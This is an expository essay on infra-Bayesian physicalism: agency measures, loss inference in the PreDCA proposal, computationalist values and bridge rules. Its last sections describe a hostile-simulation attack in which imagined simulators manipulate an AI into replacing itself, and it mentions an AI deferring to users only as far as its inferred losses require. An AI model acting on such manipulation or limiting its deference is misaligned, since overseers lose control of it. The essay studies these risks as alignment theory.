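The pair belongs to the fair C(π) if G(*h*; γ) = π(*h*) for every history *h* that passes two conditions. The first requires the universe to have run G at each earlier step, and G to have taken the action that *h* records. The theory also gives the agent a computer for running other programs, and the second condition requires the computer's outputs recorded in *h* to agree with γ. If *h* records the computer printing 42 for 7 × 9, and γ gives 63, the computer has malfunctioned and G's next action need not match π.

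Suppose G always refuses bribes. A simulator starts G with a memory of taking one and asks who paid it. Under the naive definition, a policy's score depends partly on its answer, though no agent following that policy would ever face the question. The fair definition excludes the answer because the remembered action, "take", differs from G's output, "refuse". The simulated run still happens, but the agent treats it as an external event it does not control.

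A false memory can fail the test even if G would have taken every action in it. Kosoy told Filan that a memory has to be continuous, meaning that the universe ran G on each earlier stage of it. Sleep or a general anaesthetic does not break this continuity, provided the actions and observations resume where they stopped.

Kosoy and Appel argue for the fair version on the grounds that an agent cannot learn unless it trusts its memory. Suppose G controls an irrigation gate and considers two worlds equally likely. In the first, G takes a dry reading on each of thirty days, and then the loss is 0 if it opens the gate and 2 if it keeps the gate shut. In the second, the real readings are wet, but a simulator also starts G once with a ready-made memory of thirty dry days. The loss is 10 if that simulated G opens the gate and 0 otherwise. Leaving aside what happens after wet readings, the scores are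 as follows.

| After thirty dry readings | First world | Second world, naive | Second world, fair | Average, naive | Average, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the gate | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Keep it shut | 2 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 6 |

Under the fair rule, the policy does not constrain the simulated run, so the agent has to allow for the possibility that the gate is opened in that run, whatever the policy. The second world therefore adds the same amount to both rows, and the agent acts on its readings and opens the gate. Under the naive rule it keeps the gate shut, and more readings would not change this, because the simulator can invent three thousand dry days as easily as thirty. Evidence steadily reduces the influence of a false hypothesis in ordinary learning, but under the naive rule a hypothesis about invented memories keeps all of its influence.

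The fair rule can increase the agent's expected loss, though. The simulated program is still G, so an agent that opens the gate in the first world will also open it in the simulation. If the odds in the example are right, its actual expected loss is 5, compared with 1 for the naive agent. Kosoy and Appel accept such losses to have a chance of proving that the agent learns. The rule doesn't exclude every simulation. If the simulator had run G on each of the thirty days in turn, giving it dry readings and letting it act, the memory would be continuous and the policy would also be evaluated on that run.

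Kosoy and Appel call the fair definition tentative and support it with one result, that the fair C(π) depends only on what π does on histories that π itself could produce. The proof starts from the fact that if *h* passes the two conditions, so does every earlier stage *g* of *h*. The recorded action at *g* is what G outputs there, which is also what π prescribes because (γ, α) is in C(π). So *h* contains only actions that π would have taken. In the bribery example, two policies that both refuse get the same score regardless of how they would have answered the question about the payer.

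That consistency check is far from a proof that such agents learn. Kosoy told Filan that the 2021 work had not proved any bounds on an agent's loss, though simple ones seemed achievable. For example, if an agent can find out which universe it is in through an experiment that incurs no loss, its loss should be no higher than if it had known from the start. In a separate note, Kosoy argues that an agent cannot in general learn the truth about the physical universe, because it may make an irreversible mistake first. Learning the outputs of computations is more promising, provided the agent has plenty of computing power and can ignore the side effects of using it.

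### Whether the agent follows functional decision theory

Ogren wrote in 2025 that physicalist agents use functional decision theory. Under that theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the function its decision computes, wherever anything computes that function. Under causal decision theory, it should consider only what its act causes.

The standard test is Newcomb's problem. Omega, the predictor from the betting game, offers a player a closed box and an open box containing $1,000. The player may take both boxes or only the closed one. Omega has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, reasoning that the choice cannot change what is already in the closed one.

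Suppose Omega makes its prediction by running G. When a physicalist agent supposes that G outputs "closed box only", it supposes this of both Omega's run and the player's, so the closed box is full. If it supposes that G outputs "both", the closed box is empty. If loss is the money missed out of the $1,001,000 on offer, the first policy loses $1,000 and the second loses $1,000,000. The agent therefore takes only the closed box, as functional decision theory recommends. Ogren adds that this reasoning comes more naturally to the theory than causal reasoning would, because a causal version would first have to define time or causation.

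Kosoy's own claim was more cautious. She told Filan that infra-Bayesian agents facing Newcomb's problem behave in a way "more or less equivalent" to functional decision theory, and she was describing the earlier, Cartesian work. Physicalist agents that use the fair rule do not always act as functional decision theory recommends. In the irrigation example, such an agent opens the gate. Functional decision theory would keep it shut, because the same function runs on the same input in both worlds and shutting the gate has the lower expected loss.

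Functional decision theory also normally works with a single probability distribution, whereas a physicalist agent guards against the worst distribution in a set, so the two can disagree even without a predictor. They may also differ over an opponent that runs different code with the same behaviour as G. A physicalist agent treats the two programs as linked only if they are linked in its hypotheses, which they will be if it has worked out that their outputs always match. Ogren's statement is right about the central idea and the standard cases, but too strong as a claim of general equivalence. Physicalism has one advantage, because functional decision theory needs an account of what it means to suppose that a function had a different output, and Kosoy and Appel supply an exact one.

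### Measuring how much of an agent a program is

So far G's code has been fixed while the policy varied. But G's code determines what it does, so there is one policy, written G\*, that it actually carries out. Definition 1.6 measures how good that policy is compared with policies drawn at random:

g(G | ξ; ζ, *L*) = −log₂ Pr over π from ξ of [Lpol(⌜G⌝, π, ζ) ≤ Lpol(⌜G⌝, G\*, ζ)]

Here ξ is a baseline distribution over policies and ⌜G⌝ is G's code. The code appears in Lpol because it determines which runs count as the agent's. It may also appear in the loss, since what "my own happiness" refers to depends on which program is the agent, unlike "Alice's happiness". Kosoy and Appel call g the physicalist intelligence of G.

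Suppose there are ten possible histories and two actions, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies, and suppose ξ gives each policy the same probability. If four policies do at least as well as G's, counting G's own, a randomly drawn policy does at least as well with probability 4/1,024 = 1/256, and G scores 8 bits. A program whose policy beats all the others scores 10 bits, and one whose policy comes last scores 0, because every policy does at least as well.

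This turns a rule for choosing into a definition of agency. Relative to a prior and a loss, a program is more of an agent the less likely a randomly chosen policy is to match its results. There is no threshold at which agency starts. If the universe does not run a program, and the loss depends only on what the universe runs, then the program's output does not affect the loss, so every policy ties and the program scores 0, however sophisticated its code is. Since g depends only on the ranking of policies, a program that does slightly better than its rivals scores as highly as one that does much better.

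Kosoy has discussed whether this makes agency purely a matter of behaviour. One could say that the code appears in the formula only to locate the agent in the universe. But a policy also covers which programs the agent runs on its computer and what it does with the results, steps that Kosoy compares to conscious thoughts. Two programs could therefore treat the outside world identically and still have different policies. She adds that, to identify an agent, the universe must actually run both the agent's code and the computations recorded in its history as having run on its computer.

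### Why there is no physicalist AIXI

A physicalist counterpart of AIXI would be a perfect agent, with infinite g, but Kosoy and Appel see no obvious way to define one. G must be a program that the universe could run, so g is undefined for an uncomputable agent such as AIXI.

One could widen the definition to "non-uniform" agents, which may follow a different procedure for each input instead of a single program for all of them. The difficulty then is that the best policy depends on where and how the world runs G, which in turn depends on G's code. Rewriting G to carry out that policy changes its code, and so may change which policy is best. A perfect agent would be one whose policy is already the best for an agent with exactly its code, and it is not clear that any such agent exists.

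Imperfect agents are easier to construct, at least in principle. To work out Lpol, a program needs its own code, which it can get by quining, a technique for writing programs that reproduce their own text. The technique also works in English, as in this instruction: Print this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print this twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who carries it out writes the whole instruction again. A program can likewise reconstruct its complete text from a stored copy of part of it, then use that text in a calculation instead of printing it.

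An agent can have its own source code without knowing what it will output, just as someone can have the code for a primality test without knowing whether 13,872,901,381 is prime. It can therefore still consider different possible outputs. For this reason, Kosoy and Appel expect that, once the theory covers an unlimited time horizon, a program could read its own code, search through policies by brute force and stop at one whose loss is within some small margin of the best. They hope to show that narrowing this margin can make g arbitrarily high but still finite, and they list the proof as future work.

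### Trivial programs and contrived losses

In the example with 1,024 equally likely policies, a program that always outputs 0 scores the full 10 bits if the loss is the number of histories on which the program outputs 1. Its loss is 0 and every other policy does worse, so it gets the top score even though it doesn't seem like much of an agent. For any program, we can choose a loss that favours exactly what that program does. With a uniform baseline and a free choice of loss, every program that the universe runs on all ten histories is therefore a perfect agent.

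Part of the remedy is a better baseline. G's own policy is always among those that do at least as well as G, so

g ≤ −log₂ ξ(G\*),

where ξ(G\*) is the baseline probability of that policy. Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior for ξ, which gives more weight to policies that short programs can produce. If it gives the constant policy a probability of 1/8, the constant program can never score more than 3 bits under any loss. In general, a program's score cannot exceed the length in bits of the shortest program with the same behaviour.

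That limit also applies to programs that deserve a high score. A short program that finds excellent policies by exhaustive search still scores low because its description is short. A baseline that penalized running time as well as length would give it a higher score, because few short, fast programs could match its results. Kosoy and Appel make the related point that under priors with limited computing power, an intelligent agent need not have a long description.

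The prior and the baseline matter as much as the loss. A program that does well in the worlds to which ζ gives most weight may do badly under a different prior, and the 2021 work left ζ unspecified. Even a simplicity prior depends on the programming language used to measure length. Changing the language shifts each length by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for a score of a million but could create or eliminate a score of 3. So "G is an agent" is incomplete without specifying how good G is at reducing a particular loss, given a prior and a baseline. This is enough for someone who already has a loss in mind, but someone who finds an unfamiliar program running and wants to know its goal also needs a rule for choosing among losses.

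### Finding agents and inferring their losses

Kosoy supplied such a rule in 2022 as part of PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a proposal for an AI that works out what people want and helps them get it. It weighs how well a candidate loss fits a program's behaviour against how complicated the loss is. Written in terms of losses, the weight of a candidate *L* is proportional to

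2^(−K(*L*)) / Pr over π from ξ of [Lpol(⌜G⌝, π, ζ) ≤ Lpol(⌜G⌝, G\*, ζ)] = 2^(g − K(*L*)),

where K(*L*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *L*. Each bit of intelligence that a loss reveals doubles its weight, and each bit needed to describe it halves it. If a loss takes 5 bits to describe and gives the program a score of 8, its weight is 2³ = 8. A rival that takes 12 bits and gives a score of 10 has a weight of 2⁻² = 1/4. The first is 32 times as likely to be what the program is after, even though the program serves the second one better.

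One objection is that the rule might still pick a contrived loss, such as "0 for acting exactly as this person's brain would, and 1 otherwise". This loss takes a great many bits to describe, but that number is fixed, while under a uniform baseline its score grows by one bit with every two-way decision the person makes. The score of a sensible loss grows more slowly because people make mistakes. If the person pursues it correctly in 90 per cent of decisions, its score grows by only about 0.53 bits per decision. A contrived loss that takes 500 more bits to describe would therefore overtake it after a little over a thousand decisions, and the AI would conclude that the person wanted to make every one of those mistakes.

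A simplicity baseline largely resolves this problem. The score can't exceed the length of the shortest description of the person's behaviour, and the contrived loss has to contain roughly that description, so the bits needed to specify it cancel about as much score as it can gain. A short loss that explains a lot of behaviour can have a higher net score. Even so, Kosoy suspects that the inferred loss will be somewhat ambiguous for any imperfect agent, and hopes to settle the ambiguity arbitrarily or by a cautious rule.

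The AI also has to decide whose losses to infer. Under PreDCA, it looks in each hypothesis for its own precursors. An agent is a precursor if it could have followed some policy under which the universe would never have run the AI's program. The AI then classifies the precursors and rejects a hypothesis if any of them looks like a hostile agent running a simulation to deceive it. From the remaining hypotheses, it picks out the human precursors and acts on a combination of their losses. Because it considers programs that were running before anyone switched it on, it can't change its goal by later altering the people.

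The definition of a precursor has a gap similar to the Nirvana problem. If a hypothesis implies that H certainly creates the AI, supposing that H doesn't create it leaves only a contribution of zero weight, so the test breaks down for the agents that most clearly qualify as precursors. Kosoy proposed also considering vaguer versions of the hypothesis, some of which would leave H's behaviour open, and rescaling whatever remained. She still listed possible holes in the definition among her main concerns about PreDCA. Another was that an AI confident it had identified its precursors would defer to its users only as far as the inferred losses required. Physicalist Superimitation, the successor to PreDCA, also uses the physicalist theory to detect which programs are agents and what they are trying to achieve.

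## The physicalist account of what an agent values

The measure of intelligence and the rule for inferring a program's goal both use a loss on elΓ. Such a loss can depend only on what programs output and on how much of that output physics determines. Kosoy and Appel call this a computationalist stance, in which value belongs to the computations that physical processes realize rather than to the processes themselves. They reach it by ruling out the more obvious choice, a loss on physical states.

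### Why the loss does not refer to physical states

Each physicalist hypothesis has its own set Φ of physical states. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips defines its loss on a Φ whose members are inventories of everyday objects, then comes to favour a hypothesis whose Φ consists of configurations of quantum fields. The old loss is undefined on the new states because they have no entry for paperclips. An ontological crisis occurs when, as here, the agent's best description of the world no longer includes what the agent cares about.

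One remedy is to attach a translation to every hypothesis, a map ν from Φ to a fixed set Φ₀ that describes the world in the agent's own categories. For the quantum fields, ν would map a field configuration to an inventory. But ν is another bridge rule, for values instead of observations, and Kosoy and Appel expect it to cause the same trouble. As with the covered camera, the agent would take seriously the idea that the fine-structure constant doubles once every paperclip is red. They also worry that a hostile agent in some imagined universe could arrange microscopic details so that a very short ν translates them into a copy of our world. The short translation would then make that universe look more probable than the real one.

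The set Γ, by contrast, is the same for every hypothesis, and the agent drops Φ before it calculates loss. An agent that switches from describing the world in terms of everyday objects to quantum fields therefore keeps the same loss function. Its expected loss changes only if the new physics implies that the universe runs different computations. Kosoy told Filan that a physicalist paperclip maximizer would pick some model of physics in which it can define a paperclip. It would then want the universe to run computations that simulate this model with many paperclips in it.

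A reader of the 2021 post asked what Φ contributes if the agent discards it, and why the agent shouldn't start from a prior over Γ alone. Kosoy replied that a prior over Γ would not be enough, because the loss and the supposition of a policy both also depend on the manifest facts. A prior directly on elΓ would cover enough, but it has to be the right prior. Arguably the agent gets the right one by giving more weight to simpler physical hypotheses and then applying the bridge transform.

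While answering, Kosoy noticed that a simplicity prior on elΓ might be roughly equivalent, provided the bridge transform leaves each hypothesis unchanged. The theory could then drop Φ but would still need the transform. She left open the possibility that specifying a good prior will still require Φ.

She also rejected the idea that Φ was supposed to resolve ontological crises. The theory resolves them by asserting that elΓ is the correct ontology, and further constructions translate other descriptions of the world into it. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* puts the assertion more boldly, as the view that whether something exists depends on whether the universe runs a particular computation, anywhere and in any way. How good such an assertion is depends on the details of the constructions that do the translating.

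### A selfish agent

The simplest case is an agent that cares only about its own actions and observations. It starts with a Cartesian loss *L*, which gives a number to every complete record *d* of a life, up to the time horizon. Definition 3.1 converts this into a loss on elΓ:

Lphys(γ, α) = min over *ha* in X(γ, α) of [max over complete records *d* that begin with *ha* of *L*(*d*)]

X(γ, α) is the set of experienced histories. A history *h* followed by an action *a* belongs to it if *h* meets both conditions of the fair rule and G outputs *a* on *h* in every member of α. This means the universe has run G at every stage of the record, including the last. The action need only change a memory register that the hypothesis describes, not anything in the outside world.

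Suppose G looks after a greenhouse for three nights. Each evening it sets the heater, and each morning it reads whether there was a frost. After the third reading it acts once more, which completes the record. G's Cartesian loss is the number of frosts. The first night is frosty and the other two are mild.

| Readings G has acted on | Worst complete record that begins this way | Its loss |
|---|---|---|
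| None yet | Frost, frost, frost | 3 |
| Frost | Frost, frost, frost | 3 |
| Frost, mild | Frost, mild, frost | 2 |
| Frost, mild, mild | Frost, mild, mild | 1 |

The minimum is 1, which is also the Cartesian loss of the whole record. For a single life, the minimum always comes from the last row, because a longer record leaves fewer ways to continue, so the worst continuation can only improve or stay the same. Kosoy and Appel list this agreement with the Cartesian loss among the reasons for their definition.

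Suppose someone smashes G's computer after it has acted on the second reading. The universe then never runs G on the third reading, so the last row disappears and the loss is 2. The third night was mild, but the formula counts it as a frost because G was no longer running. If the universe never runs G at all, X is empty and the formula needs a convention. The natural choice is the highest loss, 3.

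Kosoy and Appel call the definition somewhat arbitrary. It takes a minimum over experienced histories, so if several copies of G have different histories, the best-off copy determines the loss. Kosoy told a commenter that one could also build a loss by summing over programs, but that the minimum seemed less extreme. In 2021 they did, however, consider it a requirement that the loss never rise when the universe runs more computations.

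The account treats other people as programs, just as it treats the agent itself. In the conversation with Filan, Kosoy described a selfish agent as wanting the universe to run its own code on an input that corresponds to a nice bath and tasty food. A kinder agent wants the universe to run other people's programs on such inputs. It could also treat a society as one computation, made up of its members and their interactions, and prefer some outcomes of that computation to others.

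### States the agent cannot see

A loss on the agent's record still can't tell a warm room from a cold room with a candle under the thermostat. Definition 3.2 adds a set *S* of hidden states. For the thermostat, a state might consist of the room's true temperature and whether a candle is burning under the sensor. The definition uses three further ingredients:

- an observation rule *E*, which gives the reading that each state produces;
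- a set *B* of choices by nature, such as whether somebody brings a candle;
- a transition program *T*, which computes the next state from the present one, the agent's action and nature's choice.

*T* is part of what the agent means by "temperature" and "candle". It isn't a claim about how the physical world works, which the hypotheses describe instead.

A history of states, actions, readings and nature's choices is admissible if the agent experienced its visible part, its readings are those that *E* prescribes, and, according to every member of α, *T* produces each state from the one before. The loss has the same form as before. It is the minimum, over admissible histories, of the loss in the worst complete continuation.

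A reading of 20 degrees might come from a room at 20 degrees with no candle, or from a room at 5 degrees with one. In a universe with the cold room, what happens next depends on *T*'s output for "5 degrees, candle", so all members of α agree on that output. If nothing in that universe depends on *T*'s output for "20 degrees, no candle", the members of α can differ on it, and the history with the warm room is not admissible. The agent's loss therefore reflects the cold, although both histories contain the same readings.

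In this version, every admissible history includes an experienced record, so the states that follow the agent's last action always get the worst continuation. A parent with such a loss could gain nothing by arranging for a child to be provided for after the parent's death. Kosoy and Appel mention a second version that leaves the agent out of the states, so that *T* depends only on the present state and nature's choice. The agent then influences the world only through the connection its hypotheses make between G's outputs and the runs of *T*. When it supposes that it follows a different policy, it also supposes that the universe runs *T* on a different history. This seems the better model for most unselfish wishes, since it gives the agent's own record no special role.

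### Counting gliders

Kosoy and Appel work out the idea most fully for cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update at each step according to a fixed local rule. In the best known, John Conway's Game of Life, each cell is alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally.

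For each number of steps *t*, a program *Tₜ* takes the states of all the cells that could affect a given cell *t* steps later and computes that cell's state. One step requires a 3-by-3 block, and four steps a 9-by-9 block. An admissible chunk is a finite set of cells at particular steps, with a state for each, that satisfies two conditions:

- if the chunk contains a cell at some step, it also contains every earlier cell that could have affected it;
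- every member of α agrees that the programs *Tₜ* produce the later states in the chunk from the earlier ones.

The loss is the minimum, over admissible chunks, of the worst complete history of the grid that contains the chunk.

Suppose the agent's loss is 0 if there is a glider anywhere on the grid at step 4, and 1 otherwise. A glider with a border of dead cells fills a 5-by-5 block. The first condition requires a 7-by-7 block at step 3, a 9-by-9 block at step 2, an 11-by-11 block at step 1 and a 13-by-13 block at the start. The five blocks contain 25 + 49 + 81 + 121 + 169 = 445 cells.

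If a computer somewhere runs this patch for all four steps, and the state of its memory depends on each result, the chunk is admissible. Every complete history that contains it has a glider at step 4, so the loss is 0. If somebody switches the computer off after step 3, the 5-by-5 block stays undetermined. The worst history then has no glider there, even though the rule implies one, so the loss is 1. The agent therefore wants somebody to carry out the computation, because a starting position that would have produced a glider does not lower the loss by itself. The example counts gliders at step 4 because the starting cells depend on no earlier ones. Any starting pattern is therefore admissible without any computation, including one that already contains a glider.

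Let the loss be 1,000 minus the number of gliders at step 4, but never below 0. By the definition, a computer that has run a single glider leaves a loss of 0, not 999. The programs *Tₜ* take a pattern of cells as input but not its position on the grid. An admissible chunk can therefore contain a thousand copies of the 13-by-13 patch side by side, and these copies require only outputs that the one run has already settled. This fits Kosoy's view that a second identical run of a computation adds nothing, but someone who wanted many gliders would not accept this loss as a statement of what they want.

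The agent's knowledge can also cause a problem here, as it did for 2 + 2. Suppose its hypotheses include the fact that *T₄* is *T₁* applied four times, and likewise for longer runs. A one-step block has nine cells, so *T₁* has only 2⁹ = 512 possible inputs. If the agent knows the output for each, its hypotheses determine every later state of every pattern. All Game of Life histories then count as realized, even in an otherwise empty universe, and the loss is 0 whatever the agent does. The construction works only if the hypotheses leave the results of longer runs uncertain, even though the rule that determines them is short. Some uncertainty is reasonable, because an agent with limited computing power can't work out all those runs, but Definition 3.3, which covers cellular automata, doesn't specify how much.

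### Diamonds, and a theory of people

A diamond maximizer is an imaginary agent that wants as much diamond as possible. Theorists use it as a test case because diamond seems easy to describe and does not depend on what the agent sees. The agent still needs a theory of physics in which to describe diamond. It could use classical physics and define diamond by properties such as hardness and chemical behaviour, or use non-relativistic quantum mechanics and define diamond by the arrangement of its atoms.

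The two definitions may pick out the same stones in our universe but different ones elsewhere. Kosoy and Appel compare this to Twin Earth, the philosopher Hilary Putnam's imaginary planet, where a liquid that looks and behaves like water has a different chemical composition. They see no right answer, because the choice of theory determines what the agent means by "diamond". After choosing a theory, the agent treats it like a cellular automaton. A possible history of the world counts as real if the universe runs the computation that simulates the theory from the corresponding starting conditions. The loss depends on how much diamond that history contains.

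The agent's beliefs about physics can change without affecting this definition. But every member of α must agree on each output, and the real universe does not follow classical physics exactly, so a real diamond may not count as running a classical simulation correct to the last decimal place. Kosoy and Appel suggest using an incomplete theory that leaves the next state partly open and treats the gap as Knightian uncertainty. A reader asked what evidence there was that incomplete models can turn rough physics into a loss. The 2021 post supports this step by analogy with cellular automata and has no worked example for a physical theory, so the translation from old physics to new remains a plan.

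They also left open the case of a theory that gives only probabilities. The transition program must have one definite output for the members of α to agree on, and a random process has none. A programmer can make a random program definite by supplying its random bits as part of the input. One of Ogren's examples of a computation is a chatbot's answer to a question when all its random bits are 0. But this would not be enough to give a suitable loss, because if the universe ran the theory on several strings of bits, the minimum would come from the history with the most diamond, however improbable its string was.

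Kosoy and Appel think that human preferences are not very different from wanting diamonds. Most of what people value concerns people and their relations with one another, so Kosoy and Appel imagine a loss written in terms of a "theory of people" that is implicit in the human brain. Nobody has written such a theory down. It would have to define love or fairness as atomic structure defines diamond, and it would face the same difficulties with approximation and chance.

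### What a common domain makes possible

If these constructions work, an agent can care about somebody it never observes, because its loss can depend on whether the universe runs that person's program. Ogren says the theory automatically solves the problem of unobserved rewards. The theory does provide a way to state such preferences, but somebody still has to identify the programs that correspond to people.

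A second benefit is that preferences can be compared across agents, since two physicalist agents have the same preferences if their losses are the same function on elΓ. Kosoy and Appel note that this could make it easier to transfer a person's loss to an AI that has different senses and can take different actions.

Two selfish agents who each want a nice bath follow the same recipe but have different losses on elΓ, because one wants the universe to run G on the input of a nice bath and the other wants it to run G′ on that input. If someone copied a selfish person's recipe into a machine, the machine would want the bath for itself. Agents with the same loss can also disagree about which computations the universe runs.

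The third claimed benefit concerns the harm an agent might do merely by thinking. To predict how someone would react to terrible news, a powerful agent might simulate that person in such detail that the simulation suffered, which writers on AI call mindcrime. A physicalist agent has no reason to excuse mindcrime because, as Ogren explains, the agent cares whether the universe runs a mind, whether that mind runs in a human brain, on a supercomputer under Siberia or in the agent's own reasoning.

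The agent can still predict from partial knowledge. Suppose it uses rules of thumb to conclude that the person would be upset. Every member of α then includes the fact that the person would be upset, but the exact course of the reaction differs between members, so the universe has not run the whole computation. Only a full simulation would determine the rest of the reaction, and an agent that minded the result would avoid running one.

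This benefit depends on the 2025 revision, because under the original rule a loss could not rise when the universe ran another mind. Ogren adds that a fear of mindcrime may interfere with learning. An agent learns what programs output largely by running them, and an unfamiliar program might contain a mind in distress. If the agent refuses to take that risk, there may be much it can never learn. Ogren suggests making it slightly willing to take the risk, for instance by making it unconcerned about minds simulated on one trusted computer. This would let it experiment freely again but leave those minds unprotected.

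### Preferences that may not fit

A loss on elΓ can depend directly on γ, so it can express some preferences that have little to do with the physical world, such as a mathematician's hope that a conjecture is true, whether or not anyone ever proves it. Preferences about what the world is made of are harder to express.

Filan asked Kosoy about someone who wants chairs if the world runs on classical physics but sofas if it is quantum. Kosoy answered that a physicalist agent can't really have this preference, because computationalism makes no distinction between a thing and a simulation of it. Filan then described a quantum world that contains a simulation of a classical universe, and a classical world that contains a simulation of a quantum one. Kosoy agreed that the loss must be the same in both, since each world runs both computations.

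She granted that people may object to this, but said they may also find it liberating, because nobody then has to worry about whether our world is a simulation. She asked whether finding out that the universe consists of strings instead of quarks should change how much anyone likes trees and happy people.

Most readers will probably answer no for trees and happy people. Other attachments are harder to fit into this account. People queue to see an original painting and would feel cheated by an exact copy. They want to be buried in a particular place, or want tigers to survive in a forest and not only on a hard disk. Kosoy told a commenter that the loss does not depend directly on space and time, because they belong to the physical states, and that it matters whether the agent sees the red room, not where it is when it does. A defender could expand the computation to cover the painter's life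 as well as the painting. That would distinguish the original from a forgery with a different past, but a simulation of the entire history would still count as much as the history itself.

John Searle raised a related doubt in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) when he remarked that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody drenched. The physicalist can reply that it drenches the people inside the simulation, and that a loss can give separate weight to the people outside. This reply assumes that the simulated people have minds, but Searle held that minds depend on causal powers of brains that a program lacks. If he was right, an agent of Kosoy and Appel's kind could fill the universe with simulated happiness that nobody feels, and no loss on elΓ could rank this as worse than felt happiness.

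Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes a different test, a machine that would give its user any experiences they liked. Many people say they would refuse to enter it, because they want to have friends and achieve things, not only to feel that they do. A selfish physicalist agent would see no difference, since its record of actions and observations is the same either way. But a loss function that includes other people's programs can distinguish the two cases, because the universe isn't running the friends' programs if the machine only imitates their outward behavior. Physicalism therefore captures a good part of what people find missing in the machine. It can't capture the wish for flesh-and-blood friends if the machine simulates the friends completely.

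Another line of criticism starts from Putnam's argument in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, if one may match physical states to computational states freely. Any rock would then run every computation an agent valued, which would make the whole approach empty. Kosoy and Appel's test doesn't allow free matching after the fact, so a rock, like the brick, need not run anything. David Chalmers had answered Putnam similarly in the 1990s, by requiring that a system would also have behaved correctly in circumstances that did not arise.

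Filan's example is harder to deal with, because the feature that rules out his preference also prevents ontological crises. A loss still applies after a change of physics only because it does not depend on what the physics is made of. Someone who firmly cared about the difference could let the loss depend on Φ as well, but would then need the translation ν, as would an agent that worries about red paperclips.

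## Whether the boundary between agent and world is really gone

Kosoy and Appel claim that their theory replaces the Cartesian picture entirely. A physicalist hypothesis describes the whole universe, including the agent's body, from no particular point of view. Ogren adds that the agent learns about this body the same way it learns about anything else. No hypothesis needs a bridge rule, because the agent uses its source code to find its place in the world.

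Events that are simple only from the agent's point of view then get no special treatment. In the covered-camera example, ten extra bits tied the fine-structure constant to black pixels. A physicalist version of that hypothesis would have to specify when the universe runs G on a black image, which Kosoy and Appel estimate would add about the length of G's source code. If that code is a million bits long, the hypothesis gets almost no prior weight.

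The agent's existence also becomes something a theory can explain. Suppose two theories about the history of the world have equal prior probability, and the universe runs G with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.001 under the second. G's policy normally makes no difference to the loss if the universe doesn't run G. So if the stakes are otherwise equal, the first theory has 900 times as much influence on the agent's choices. A theory on which the universe runs G on every possible input also usually has little influence, because everything happens whatever the policy is.

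### Hostile simulations

Bridge rules also expose a Cartesian agent to an attack that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described and Kosoy explained to Filan. In this attack, the inhabitants of a hypothetical universe with fairly simple laws want to influence ours. They know that people here are building a powerful AI, so they simulate it receiving the observations it would receive here. They write those observations into something easy to describe in terms of their physics, such as the spins of some electrons.

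The AI now has two explanations for what it sees. The ordinary explanation needs a long bridge rule from fields to pixels, and leaves it a brute fact that the AI is this machine and not a clump of dust in outer space. In the other, the bridge rule is short, and the AI sees what it sees because the simulators chose to attack it. The simulators don't have to exist, as long as the AI considers the hypothesis and understands such beings well enough to predict what they would want.

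The simulators let the simulation diverge from our world at a moment they choose. In the simulation, something wonderful happens if the AI replaces itself with a program they prefer, and something horrible happens if it doesn't. The AI replaces itself, and the wonderful event doesn't happen. This refutes the simulation hypothesis, but the old AI is already gone. Filan mentioned a variant in which the simulators threaten disaster if the AI ever departs from a certain policy, so an AI that always follows the policy never discovers that the threat was empty.

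Kosoy's example was a simulation hypothesis 100 bits shorter than the true one, which makes it 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as likely. The following made-up lengths, in bits, show how this could happen.

| | Our universe | Simulators' universe |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Bridge rule | 400 | 250 |
| Total for a Cartesian agent | 1,400 | 1,300 |
| Total for a physicalist agent | 1,000 | 1,050 |

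Without the bridge rules, our universe is 2⁵⁰ times as likely as the simulators'. But if the simulators' physics took only 990 bits, even the physicalist agent would favour their universe by about a thousand to one. Kosoy and Appel say that attacks remain possible and claim only that the hostile hypotheses should no longer be overwhelmingly likely. They hope this will allow defences based on consensus, presumably meaning that the agent would act only when its leading hypotheses agree. Such a defence needs the true hypothesis to be among the leaders, which it wouldn't be if the odds against it were 10³⁰ to one.

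### How much a bridge rule costs

A defender of the Cartesian picture can reply that a bridge rule adds little complexity to a hypothesis. Once the hypothesis describes the universe, it might take only a thousand bits or so to pick out one computer and specify how its memory encodes pixels. An agent with a universal prior would learn this rule after few mistakes.

Suppose the correct rule has *n* bits and predicts every observation exactly, so it starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ. The agent predicts each bit by a weighted vote of its hypotheses. Whenever the vote is wrong, hypotheses with at least half of the remaining weight have failed, and the agent drops them. After *n* mistakes, the total weight is at most 2⁻ⁿ, so only the correct rule can be left. If the correct rule has a thousand bits, the agent therefore makes at most a thousand mistakes, and a single camera image contains more bits than that.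 Critics of AIXI worry that it might drop an anvil on its head because it doesn't think of itself as part of the world. Hutter has reportedly always insisted that it would not, since dualism is no problem for humans.

Kosoy and Appel grant that a bridge rule is short compared with a description of the state of the universe, though they think it is probably longer than the laws of physics. Their main answer is that learning time can grow much faster than description length. Suppose an agent gets a reward only if it enters the right password of *n* binary digits, and it may keep trying. The password takes *n* bits to describe, but finding it takes on the order of 2ⁿ tries. With 20 digits there are 1,048,576 possibilities, so the agent needs about half a million tries on average, and ten more digits multiply that by 1,024. The bound on mistakes still holds, but it doesn't help the agent find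 the password, because a predictor that always expects the next try to fail makes only one mistake, on the try that succeeds.

The theory of AIXI has a related gap between prediction and action. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that the choice of programming language changes the bounds for Solomonoff's prediction method only by a constant. They knew of no such theorem for AIXI and describe unlucky choices of language that make AIXI misbehave drastically.

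Still, a wrong guess eliminates only one password, whereas one camera image can eliminate a vast number of bridge rules, and an agent learns something each time it moves its arm and watches the result. The password example shows that description length is a poor guide to learning time in general, but not that bridge rules are slow to learn. Hostile simulations provide a better argument. A thousand small mistakes may be tolerable, but a hostile hypothesis can predict perfectly until a single mistake would do intolerable harm.

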